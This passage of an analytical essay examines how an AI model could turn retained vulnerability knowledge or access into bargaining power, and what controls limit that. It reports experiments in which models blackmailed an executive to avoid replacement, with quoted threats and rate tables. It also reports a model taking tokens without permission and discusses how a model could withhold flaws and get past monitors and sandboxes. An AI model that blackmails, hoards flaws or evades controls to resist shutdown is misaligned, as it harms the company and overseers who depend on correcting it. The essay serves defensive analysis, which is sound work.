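The FBI relied partly on genetic tests that linked the spores in the letters to a flask in Ivins's care. At the FBI's request, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this work. In 2011 the council found the genetic evidence consistent with the flask being the source, but concluded that science alone could not definitively establish where the spores came from. By the FBI's count, more than 100 people had also had access to material from the flask. The bureau responded to the council's report by saying it had never relied on the science alone, and pointed to other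 evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late hours in the laboratory.

According to the Justice Department, Ivins feared that his vaccine program was failing and wanted to show that the country needed it. If that is right, he could pursue this goal without making any demands, because the attacks made his defensive work more valuable. Government spending on biodefence rose steeply afterwards.

The United States tightened its personnel rules in stages. A 2002 law required the FBI to check the background of anyone who would handle the pathogens and toxins on a government list. In 2010, after the case against Ivins became public, President Obama ordered stricter protection for the most dangerous of these. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts concluded that Ivins's mental-health history should have kept him from getting a security clearance. Rules that followed Obama's order in 2012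 require laboratories to assess people's suitability before and after giving them access to the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and to have staff report worrying behavior by colleagues or themselves.

Checks like these draw on years of medical records, references and daily contact with colleagues. A newly released model has no such history, so its users must rely largely on the developer's tests. The rules also work partly by keeping unsuitable people away from dangerous material, which Ivins had in his laboratory. A model that can act only through a computer has no such material, and would need a person or an automated laboratory to turn its knowledge into a physical threat.

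## How retained knowledge or access could become bargaining power

A model that kept a password, knowledge of a software flaw or an unpublished laboratory result could bargain with it only if someone were willing to give the model something in return. Their willingness would depend on what they believed, how badly they could be harmed, and what other options they had. Economists and strategists have studied this kind of bargaining since the early Cold War, but almost always between people or governments.

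### What a threat needs

The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). For a threat to work, the person making it must be able to do harm, and the target must believe that the harm will follow a refusal. The target also needs some assurance that giving in will prevent it. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" works only if it implies "And if you stop I won't."

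*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has but costs her $500. She demands $1,000 from him for not pressing it.

Suppose Bob thinks Alice will press the button with probability *p* if he refuses. Refusing then costs him $10,000 × *p* on average. If he trusts her to stop once she has the money, he should pay whenever *p* is above 10%. He has some reason to think *p* is lower, because pressing the button after he has refused would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing.

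But Alice still has the button after Bob pays. If she then presses it with probability *q*, paying costs him an average of $1,000 + $9,000 × *q*. With *q* at 20%, he should pay only if *p* is above 28%. If paying makes no difference to what she does, then *q* equals *p* and he should never pay, however likely the harm is.

If an electrician can disconnect the button for $100 before Alice presses it, Bob shouldn't pay her more than $100, even though she is threatening to destroy $10,000.

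### Why secret software flaws make poor threats

It is hard to threaten a company with a secret software flaw, because a vague description sounds like a bluff and a precise one tells the company what to patch.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) discusses several dozen common claims about cyber conflict, including the claim that advantage comes mostly from using a capability rather than having it. The reasoning is that a government can show off a nuclear missile without making it less dangerous, but telling an opponent too much about a cyberattack lets the opponent stop it.

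Lohn thinks the claim is somewhat overstated. Governments and companies already assume that a good enough team can break into any system given enough time, and they take such teams seriously without knowing which flaws they have found. A team that discloses a flaw can no longer rely on it, but it keeps its general skill at finding others.

With an AI model, however, the target can often use the same skill. Lohn expected that once AI tools reached expert level, defenders could run them on their own systems to see what an attacker would find, and members of Project Glasswing now do this. If the water company's model hinted at an unreported flaw, the company could pay for a new search, preferably with another developer's model, because a second copy of the same model might withhold the same flaw.

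Someone else may find a secret flaw, or a routine update may remove it by accident, so the holder is under pressure to use it soon. Lohn adds that superiority in this field is fleeting, because a few innovations could make the leading country's or company's AI obsolete.

An undisclosed vulnerability is an especially unreliable source of leverage for a model that wants to avoid replacement. The model's successor will usually be better at finding flaws and may well search the same code. If it found the vulnerability, the secret would lose its value at about the time the old model had most reason to use it.

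Lohn also describes an opposite effect. If AI makes new flaws easy to find, attackers can look for one when they need it instead of maintaining a collection. A model that could find flaws that easily would be dangerous to its client even if it had retained nothing from its work.

### Harm that nobody can repair quickly

Ransomware gangs show that extortion by computer can work very well, but they make their demand after they have locked or copied the victim's files. The victim doesn't need convincing that the threat is real, and finding out how the gang got in doesn't unlock the files or retrieve the copies. Terry Childs had a similar hold over San Francisco, because knowing that he had the passwords didn't give the city access.

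The leverage a threat provides depends largely on how long the target stays exposed after learning of it. A company can often patch a web service within days, but it may have to wait months before it can stop a power plant's control system to patch it. Replacing weak cryptography takes years, and a biological weakness may have no remedy. By this measure, knowledge from biodefence work would be the most worrying for a misaligned model to have, although it would also be the hardest for the model to confirm.

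Even with retained knowledge or access, a model would have less bargaining power over a company than a gang or a foreign state would, because the company may control the computers the model runs on. A threat would give the company a strong reason to switch the model off. That would be harder if the company couldn't run its pumps or its network without the model.

Threats can also work on a target that doesn't recognize them. *Implicit extortion* describes someone who asks for $100 every day and launches a damaging cyberattack on any day the target doesn't pay. A person would recognize the extortion at once, but a simple learning algorithm might learn only that paying gives better results, and keep paying. People who put one AI system in charge of another would have to consider this risk.

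### The 2025 blackmail experiments

The best-known evidence that a model might threaten someone comes from experiments Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Each model played Alex, an AI agent that handled email for a fictional company and could send messages without approval.

In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests. The emails revealed that the company was turning towards a more global strategy, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to replace Alex with a system that had opposite goals. They also revealed that Johnson was having an affair. Nobody told the models to blackmail him. In an earlier run of this scenario, Claude Opus 4 made both the threat and the assurance that Schelling described. It threatened to expose the affair and added, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and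 this information remains confidential."

A second version removed the conflict over goals by making the replacement a better system with the same priorities. The researchers ran each model 100 times in each version.

| Model | Blackmail rate: replacement and conflicting goals | Blackmail rate: replacement only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
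| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10% | 1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

With 100 runs, differences of a few points mean little, but the differences between the columns are large. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson in most runs when it had a goal to defend and never when it faced only replacement. For Claude Opus 4, having a goal to defend made little difference.

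No model used the affair in a control version with neither a replacement nor a conflict, so knowing a damaging secret was not enough by itself. Instructions not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Claude Opus 4's rate of doing so from 96% to 37%, a large drop but still high enough to concern an employer.

### How artificial the tests were

The obvious objection is that the researchers rigged the scenario. They repeatedly adjusted it to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and they closed off the alternatives. Colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, the chief executive was out of reach, and Johnson's possible successors agreed with him. Anthropic acknowledges that putting all the important facts so close together may have led the models to act as if they were meant to use them.

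The researchers reply mainly by citing another test, in which they asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in an evaluation. In 500 runs, it stated that the situation was real 107 times and blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of those. It judged the situation a test 324 times and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those. In the remaining runs, it did not say clearly either way. If models behave worse when they think the stakes are real, a more realistic scenario might produce more blackmail, so the published rates could be too low.

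That reply is a good answer to the idea that the models were only playing along, but it doesn't prove that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. The model itself judged whether the situation was real in each run, so whatever led it to call the situation real may also have made it more willing to threaten Johnson. The researchers also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behavior.

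Salib (2025), a law professor at the University of Houston, answers the objection differently in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*. He accepts that many of the models would have tried persuasion first if they had thought it could work. But he argues that real models will often have few options too, since companies routinely replace old models and are unlikely to stop because a model asks them to.

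Even taken at face value, the experiment leaves out much of what latent leverage would require. Alex came across the secret just before using it and never had to store it or hide it from anyone. Johnson also couldn't undo the affair, whereas a company can patch a software vulnerability. The tests therefore measured whether a model would make a threat when the scenario had already supplied an effective one.

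Anthropic reported in 2026 that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had avoided blackmail entirely in this evaluation. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that Anthropic partly blames its models' misbehavior on dystopian science fiction in their training data.

The improvement is probably real, but a perfect score on a famous test is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scenario and its code have been public since 2025 and newer models often identify such scenarios as possible tests. Outside such scenarios, the agents that broke into Hugging Face apparently did not try to bargain with what they took.

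### Offering deals to misaligned models

Some researchers think people should start the bargaining. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* opens with a fictional model, CoCo-Q, that works at an AI company in 2028. CoCo-Q is misaligned and would like to take over, but knows it probably can't. It finds several security flaws in its data center and doesn't report them. Later that year, a more capable misaligned model replaces it and does take over.

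CoCo-Q has latent leverage in almost exactly the sense used here, but gets nothing for it. Redwood Research proposes that the company buy this leverage by donating to a foundation whose trustees represent the model's interests. In return, the model would reveal the flaws it knows about, stop sabotaging research and demonstrate how it is misaligned. Most of the money would be withheld until people had better tools for checking whether the model had kept its side of the deal.

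A model like CoCo-Q might agree because its alternatives are poor. Redwood Research's proposal is mainly for models with less than about a 1% chance of gaining lasting control. Such a model expects a successor to make it obsolete. If that successor didn't share its goals and took over, both the model and the company would lose.

The main obstacle to a deal is trust. A model that admits to being misaligned gives its developer a reason to retrain it and may get nothing in return. By default, only the people involved would remember the negotiation. Researchers routinely lie to models in tests, so a model has good reason to suspect that a generous offer is another test. Transformer describes one proposal, in which developers would mark genuine offers with a special tag that they never use when lying.

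People have trouble trusting the model, too. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* points out that a model could hand over some code containing a backdoor while holding something else back for later. The buyer wouldn't know what was missing, just as the reader of a bug report doesn't know what it omits. The essay therefore favors buying things that people can check immediately, such as proof that the model is misaligned, over buying a promise not to take over.

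Such deals might reduce the risk of an AI takeover only slightly. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AI* roughly estimates that if an AI company promised 10% of its equity for payments to AIs, the risk would fall by about a hundredth of its current level, or around 0.1 percentage points.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests making deals cheaper by training models to dislike gambles. A model that cares only about the average outcome would prefer a 1% chance of $1 billion to a certain $1,000, because the gamble is worth $10 million on average. A strongly risk-averse model would take the $1,000. Forethought thinks payments of around 10 cents a day could be enough, and developers could easily build a record of paying sums that small. The plan requires that training can give a model the right attitude to risk even when it has failed to give it the right goals.

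Researchers have made at least one real payment on an AI model's behalf. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, sometimes with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money had no more effect than offering to bring the model's objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. If that result holds for newer models, a way to complain might achieve much of what a payment would, with less risk of rewarding threats.

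### The argument for contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, go further than individual deals and argue that the law should let capable AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They start with a simple game between humans and AIs with somewhat different goals, in which higher numbers are better.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
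| --- | --- | --- |
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. So both attack and end up with 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

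Salib and Goldstein propose ordinary trade as a solution. An AI might supply a vaccine, for example, in return for computing time. A court can enforce a contract that small, and the two sides can then make another. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have gained by a surprise attack. Each side then gains more from peace than from attacking, provided it expects the other to keep the peace.

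They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and suggest that including it would generally just require more trades. That is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each trade is worth 99.9% as much as the one before, an endless series of trades adds up to only 3,000. For the total to pass 5,000, each trade has to be worth more than 99.94% as much as the one before.

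The chance of being replaced has the same effect. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being replaced after each trade can expect about 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total. The argument is therefore weakest for a model that expects to be switched off soon, as in both the water-company story and the blackmail tests. It would be stronger if the model had property that it could still direct towards its goals after being replaced.

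Another difficulty is that an AI able to improve its chance of winning a conflict could demand more in a peaceful settlement, which gives it a reason to collect unreported flaws and spare passwords. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Fighting is therefore worth 40% of the total to each side, and neither should settle for less. If the AI could raise its chance of winning to 60%, fighting would be worth 48% to it, and it could hold out for a larger share.

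Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to AI rights, such as a ban on using new resources to become more dangerous to humans. They would also deny AIs broad privacy rights, because AIs could use privacy to develop new abilities in secret, and conflict is more likely when the sides can't judge each other's strength. A hidden store of vulnerabilities would cause the same problem, and the ban would be hard to enforce while the store stayed hidden.

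### Telling a trade from extortion

Salib and Goldstein stress the difference between exchanges that leave both sides better off and transfers that help one side at the other's expense. Trading a vaccine for computing time is clearly an exchange, while paying someone not to attack is a transfer, even if both sides sign a contract.

The water-company model's offer is harder to classify. The model will reveal the second flaw if the company keeps it in service. This deal leaves the company better off than if the model stays silent, but worse off than if the model had done its job and reported both flaws.

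An American court dealt with a similar problem in 1902, in *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico*. Fishermen had agreed on their pay in San Francisco before sailing to Alaska for the salmon season. When they arrived, they stopped work and demanded higher pay. The company's superintendent couldn't find other workers in time and agreed, but the company later refused to pay the extra. The court sided with the company because the men had promised only to do work they already owed.

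By that standard, the water company owes its model nothing for the second flaw. It could accept the model's offer, repair the flaw and replace the model anyway. But the next model might hear about the broken deal and have less reason to believe any offer, including the ones that Redwood Research wants companies to make. A company that wants its promises believed but refuses to reward extortion has to decide beforehand which demands it will honor.

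Redwood Research suggests paying only models that are actually scheming and can help, to avoid wasting money on models that merely claim to have something to confess. But this also makes scheming a condition of getting paid. Transformer raises this worry about a $5,000 bounty for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which a model could take as advice to scheme, avoid getting caught and "keep the receipts".

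One way around this would be to pay every model a small, regular amount for honest work, as Forethought's proposal could allow. A model would then gain nothing extra by hoarding flaws. But a model that already had a store of them would have no special reason to hand it over, so regular payments would be better at preventing new hoards than at recovering old ones.

One reader, commenting on *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, objects to companies negotiating at all. The reader argues that technology companies have no authority to bargain on behalf of their governments or humanity, and that governments would strongly disapprove. The author agrees that companies lack this authority and would be happy for governments that take the risk seriously to do the bargaining.

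### Which steps have happened

For latent leverage to become bargaining power, several things have to happen in order. The evidence for them is very uneven.

| Step | Best evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| A model finds weaknesses or gains access | Common in real defensive work |
| The knowledge or access outlasts the session | Real cases, all apparently by-products of other aims |
| A model deliberately withholds a flaw | Only a model that researchers trained to do it |
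| A model threatens someone with what it knows | Only staged tests, mostly with models from 2025 or earlier |
| The target can't remove the danger in time | Real cases with human extorters, none known with a model |
| The target gives the model what it wants | No known case |

The evidence for different steps also comes from different models with different motives. OpenAI's agents were trying to cheat on a test, Finke and colleagues had trained their model to withhold flaws, and the models that blackmailed Johnson had kept nothing from earlier work. Treating these as a single model that did everything would be a mistake.

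People have already used AI for extortion. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and write the ransom demands. The criminal held the leverage, having chosen the victims and standing to collect the money.

The last two steps depend mainly on the target. The blackmail tests recorded what the models did, so they don't show whether a real executive would have given in. A company can't be sure what its model has kept, but it can decide in advance how quickly it could repair its systems and who else could run them.

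## Dividing the work and limiting access

A company can also decide in advance how much any one model may see and do. Governments, banks and engineers worked out rules for this long before AI, because they depended on people who might steal secrets, make mistakes or fall out with their managers. Most of these rules also work for models, but two copies of a model have far more in common than two employees do.

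### The usual precautions

Need-to-know means giving each worker only the information the task requires. A model inspecting the water company's pump software doesn't need a map of which hospitals depend on which pumps. Without the map, it might find a flaw but lack the information to tell where the flaw would do the most harm.

This rule often conflicts with efficient defence. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman advises companies to give an AI agent their accumulated findings from scanners, bug bounties and earlier assessments, so that it can work out which are real and what to fix first. This probably gets flaws repaired sooner, which removes the leverage altogether. Until the repairs are finished, though, one agent has a list of nearly every weakness the company knows about.

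Under the principle of least privilege, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, every program and user should have only the permissions needed to do the job. A model that can read code but not change it can't plant a flaw, though it might still fail to report one. Brockman recommends that companies start roughly this way, with a read-only scan of a single collection of code.

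Short-lived credentials are passwords and keys that expire automatically, so they stop working even if everyone has forgotten them. If a company's agents create 50 keys a day and each lasts an hour, about two are valid at any moment. If each lasts a year, more than 18,000 are valid, and someone has to find the one that poses a risk.

Requiring two people to approve a sensitive step prevents anyone from taking it alone. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had administered computers for the NSA, gave journalists a large collection of its secret documents. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, then announced a two-person rule for system administrators. He also said the NSA would cut about 90% of its administrators and automate much of their work. Automation reduces the number of people who could leak, but if an AI agent takes over the work, it gets the administrator's access. Requiring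 a second person's approval would stop such an agent from widening its own permissions unnoticed, unless the approver gets so many requests that they stop reading them.

Separation of duties splits a job so that nobody checks their own work. Nick Leeson ran both the trading and the settlement of trades for Barings Bank in Singapore, so he could hide his losses in the records meant to reveal them. The losses reached about £827 million and destroyed the bank in 1995. Software repair can be divided in the same way, with one party looking for flaws, another writing the repairs, and a third testing and approving them. If one model does all three, it controls both the description of the problem and the evidence that the problem has been fixed.

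Brockman's experience shows how tempting it is to skip this. He asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. He then asked it to fix them, which took about an hour and included changes to settings he wouldn't have known how to configure. That is fine for a personal site, but a waterworks owner who couldn't judge the changes would have to find someone who could.

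An isolated network keeps computers from exchanging data with the outside world or with each other. A model working there can't collect passwords from other systems, and sessions on separate networks can't send each other information. A simple configuration mistake can break the isolation, so it needs regular checks. Anthropic runs automatic tests on some infrastructure code to confirm that machines meant to be separated can't send each other traffic.

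At the end of a job, the company can also delete the model's working memory, meaning its notes, temporary files and saved conversations. An employer can't erase what a departing employee remembers. In the water-company story, deletion would have removed the note about the second flaw. It helps most with knowledge that a model couldn't easily get again, such as unpublished laboratory results.

### Insider rules written for people

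The memorandum on insider risk by Pistillo and colleagues recommends that the US government treat AI models in sensitive work much as it treats staff with security clearances. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, and the AI Policy Network, a US advocacy group, published it in June 2026.

The usual definition has two parts, authorized access and harm. Models on government networks clearly have authorized access. Official US guidance also counts a "special understanding" of an organization, as well as access. This matters for latent leverage because a model that has inspected an agency's network may know the network's weak points even after the model's password expires, if that knowledge is still stored somewhere.

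Pistillo and colleagues cite experiments in which models sabotaged work, blackmailed people or tried to copy themselves. They also cite ordinary mistakes, and conclude that the insider risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

Most US insider-risk rules, however, refer to "a person" or define an insider as "personnel". An agency could follow every rule for vetting and watching its staff without applying any of them to a model that reads the same files. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that models may therefore pose a higher risk than people. This gap in the rules doesn't establish that on its own, because an agency may already restrict the model under its rules for software and networks. But a rule meant to keep intruders out of a program won't necessarily help if the program acts against its owner.

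The memorandum makes three recommendations:

1. Agencies should test each model adversarially in the circumstances where they will use it, to see whether it can misuse its access and whether it tends to.
2. They should monitor it continuously while it works, and promptly report and block misaligned actions.
3. They should keep improving control measures that would prevent harm even if a model got past the tests and the monitoring.

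Agencies would also decide in advance which behaviors disqualify a model from access, and how to contain a model that shows them, revoke its permissions and review what happened.

The first two recommendations suit models better than people. An agency can put the same model through the same temptation a thousand times and record everything it writes at work. A human candidate would remember the first test and would probably refuse to be recorded so thoroughly. However, the threat of punishment does a lot to restrain human insiders, and a penalty like Terry Childs's prison sentence probably wouldn't deter a model.

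Disqualification is the hardest part to transfer to AI systems. An agency that revokes an employee's clearance loses only that employee, but a model that misbehaves in one office may also be in use in hundreds of others, and withdrawing it everywhere could halt their work. Managers would therefore have a strong reason to treat the incident as a local fault. It would help to decide beforehand what evidence would justify a wider withdrawal, as the memorandum's call for advance criteria implies.

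### Anthropic's controls

In its April update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists the main measures that protect its model weights and other sensitive resources. Several of them directly apply the older practices.

| Control | What it makes harder |
| --- | --- |
| A second employee approves access to weights and other sensitive resources | Getting in with one compromised account |
| Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour | Using a stolen credential for long |
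| Network limits slow the flow of data out of sensitive environments | Copying the weights out quickly or unnoticed |
| Separate networks hold systems of different sensitivity | Moving from a weakly protected system to a strongly protected one |
| Sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved locations | Using a stolen key from elsewhere |
| Staff devices run only approved software | Running malicious programs |

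Anthropic designed this program to protect against criminals, activists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It says the program does not cover states with advanced capabilities or "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. A model that helps engineers run those systems could come close to fitting that description.

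Limits on outgoing data also protect model weights better than they protect knowledge of software flaws. Weights take up terabytes, so a limit can make stealing them slow and conspicuous, but a description of a flaw fits on a page and can pass under the same limit. For the knowledge a model gains from defensive work, the useful controls are therefore those that limit what it may read.

Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls at Anthropic. This limit is sensible because its predecessor took tokens without permission. Anthropic says it occasionally gives the model relatively sensitive internal access, which increases the risk of exposing sensitive data. For the model's most autonomous work, the company uses a sandbox or a classifier that can block actions. Anthropic hadn't evaluated these measures against the six risk pathways in its assessment. It thinks the model could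 probably get past at least one of the measures, but expects them to reduce the risk slightly and make misbehavior easier to detect.

Anthropic also considers how harmful aims could spread from one copy of the model to others. A copy that developed such aims in an unusual situation would have to pass them on through messages, shared code or other text, and people or automated monitors watch those channels. If a large piece of text carrying those aims reached hundreds of copies over a few days, Anthropic thinks someone would probably come across it.

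This is a fairly good argument against a complicated plot involving many sessions. It is weaker against latent leverage, which could be a single flaw described in one sentence that only one later session needs to read.

### OpenAI's isolation and central halt

OpenAI rebuilt much of its research infrastructure after the Hugging Face intrusion. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by August the company had begun isolating workloads more strictly, removing potentially vulnerable shared services, and reducing standing privileges (permissions that stay active when unused). It designed the new network controls so that breaking into one workload would not by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. OpenAI delayed a significant number of research jobs until it could move them to the new environments, and it estimated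 that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored.

In October OpenAI went further, saying it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the resulting system. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes three layers of isolation around training. Sandboxes restrict what a model can use, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

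According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that more capable models might still get through its layers of defense, so it keeps testing those defenses with its own strongest models. Anthropic tests its sandboxes in a similar way. Both companies depend on the testing model to report what it finds, which is a weakness in these tests.

If a barrier fails, OpenAI can stop the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects to every research job running a model and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. As 日本時事新聞 explains, the halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The delay occurs because the system briefly stores permission checks, and OpenAI is working to reduce it to zero. Output also stops if Control Room goes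 down.

The 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic rule triggers the stop. In September, a research model gained limited internet access. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the work. 日本時事新聞 reports that jobs now stop automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, which should save far more time than shortening the 35 seconds would.

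These measures are strictest in research, where models usually hold few secrets belonging to other organizations. Once OpenAI's staff start using a new model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages, its source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and then relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. Defensive work for clients comes later, and what a model can see at that stage depends largely on the clients' own permissions. Halting a model centrally can stop it from misusing a password, but someone still has to cancel the password and undo the model's changes.

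### The unauthorized use of Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview failed almost immediately. In a case the company confirmed in April 2026, contractors on its feedback platforms were able to use the model for about two weeks. They didn't need the weights, so the limits on copying terabytes of data didn't apply. They had a working key that gave them more access than their job required, which least privilege should prevent. The key also stayed valid for much too long. If it had expired every hour, the contractors would have had to replace it hundreds of times, with many more chances for someone to notice.

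Anthropic acted quickly once an outsider reported the problem. Its failure to detect it in the two weeks before that is harder to excuse, because a company that restricts a model for safety reasons should notice when people outside the permitted group are using it.

The incident also shows that vetting official customers secures only one route to the model. Contractors, employees and testers had their own routes, and Anthropic had vetted those people less carefully than the banks and technology companies on its public list. The case did not involve a misaligned model, but a key that gives a contractor too much access would give the same access to an agent working in the contractor's account.

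### Many copies of the same model

Need-to-know and separation of duties both assume that different workers know different things. Suppose the water company hires three engineers, one for the pumps, one for the control room and one for the backup power. Each knows a third of the system and would need to talk to the others to misuse that knowledge.

Three copies of one model could divide the work in the same way. Each copy would read only its own files and wouldn't learn what the others had found unless something connected their sessions. This might keep the findings separate more reliably than dividing the work among people, who share offices and talk to each other. The company could also delete each copy's notes once that copy finished.

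Dividing the work among different copies of a model limits how much any one session knows about the company. But the copies still share what the model learned in training, including any tendency to withhold certain findings, so one copy is not much of an independent check on another.

A second reviewer helps more when its mistakes are unrelated to the first reviewer's. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of planted flaws. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same flaw 1% of the time. If they always miss the same flaws, the figure stays at 10%. Two copies of one model would probably fall in between, since their answers vary from run to run. A person or another developer's model would usually be a better second reviewer than a copy, although models from different developers learn from much of the same public text and may miss some of the same flaws.

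OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, "including defending against other models". If one family of models wrote the code, searched it for flaws, approved the repairs and monitored the network, one set of weights would fill four roles that an organization chart might list as separate.

Training can also undo a separation that worked during the job. If the developer used the three sessions' transcripts to train its next model, that model's weights might hold parts of all three. The same could happen across clients, so that one model holds details of a bank's network and a power company's control system, though neither company agreed to this. Clients who want the separation to last therefore need the developer to promise not to train on their data, including logs kept for safety monitoring.

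A shared memory or ticket system can pass information between compartments without any training. An agent that follows Brockman's advice and reads every past assessment will learn what the separate sessions found.

### Flaws that nobody sees in fragments

Dividing the work seriously hampers defenders, because many dangerous weaknesses involve several parts of a system. Brockman thought many of the 13 issues on his website were probably harmless alone, but that an attacker might combine them with other weaknesses to significant effect. A reviewer who saw only one of them might reasonably have ignored it.

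Suppose a system has 100 parts, and a certain kind of flaw can be found only by looking at two particular parts together. There are 4,950 possible pairs. If ten sessions each read a different ten parts, they cover 450 pairs, or about 9%, and no session sees both parts of any remaining pair.

The company could let the sessions overlap by sorting the parts into ten groups of ten and running one session for each pair of groups, or 45 sessions in all. Every pair of parts would then appear in at least one session, and no session would see more than a fifth of the system. But the sessions would read 900 parts in total, nine times as many as before, and they could still miss a flaw that involves three groups. The company could avoid much of this extra reading by overlapping only the parts that connect to each other.

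The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had this problem with people. The army kept workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from knowing what the material was for. This secrecy protected the project from spies but made an accident more likely. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a colleague from the bomb laboratory visited the plant and found workers handling uranium in a way that could become dangerous as they produced more of it. The workers didn't know enough physics to see the danger. The army eventually let Feynman explain it to them, and the engineers changed the plant.

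Governments have since alternated between sharing information more widely and restricting it. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, found that US agencies had failed to combine what each knew, and it called for a culture of sharing. The State Department had made many of its diplomatic cables available on a network it shared with the military. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq and one of the human insiders in the memorandum, copied about 250,000 of them for WikiLeaks. The department then cut off the network's access to its cable collection.

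A reasonable compromise for AI defence might be to let one session study the whole design without being able to change anything, log in anywhere or save notes, while other sessions with narrow access make the repairs. The first session's report would still contain a valuable list of weaknesses, but the company would hold that list, and the session would keep nothing once the company deleted its working memory.

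### Deletion and evidence

A company can take knowledge away from the model by deleting its working memory. If the company deletes every record of the session, it also removes evidence that people might later need to check what the model did. These two kinds of deletion are easy to confuse because the same conversation may serve as both the model's memory and the company's log.

Anthropic retains data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, which gives investigators time to follow up an alarm and limits how much a thief could find in the archive on any one day. But some problems take longer than that to surface. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false homicide tip 81 days after Claude sent it. If a customer's model did something similar and nobody noticed for that long, Anthropic's copy of the session would have been deleted about seven weeks earlier.

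Withheld flaws would often take even longer to discover. Suppose a model inspects the pump software in March and reports nothing serious, and another scanner finds a dangerous flaw in August. The missed flaw alone is weak evidence about the first model's honesty. A transcript might be much stronger evidence, because it could show whether the model had opened the faulty file, tested the flaw or mentioned it in its reasoning. But a provider that keeps data for 30 days would have deleted the transcript by August.

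Keeping records for a long time has already proved useful at Anthropic. After the eleven-month gap in its biological filters, the company could still search what contractors had typed during that time. If it had kept records for only 30 days, it would have known about the failure but been unable to examine most of what they typed.

Many clients, such as a bank that lets a model read its code, may not want the provider to keep a copy of anything. In September 2026, Anthropic introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for these customers. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that the system combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. This seems to work well for catching a user who asks for help with an attack, because the request can trigger an alert. It is less suited to catching an omission by the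 model that looks harmless at the time and becomes suspicious only months later.

The client can keep the records instead. The water company could store the full transcripts on a system that no model can reach, require two people to approve any access, and delete everything from the model's workspace. The company already has the flawed software, so keeping the transcripts itself would add less to its risk than leaving a copy with the provider. But it would have to protect them until the flaws were repaired, and a small utility may be worse at that than Anthropic.

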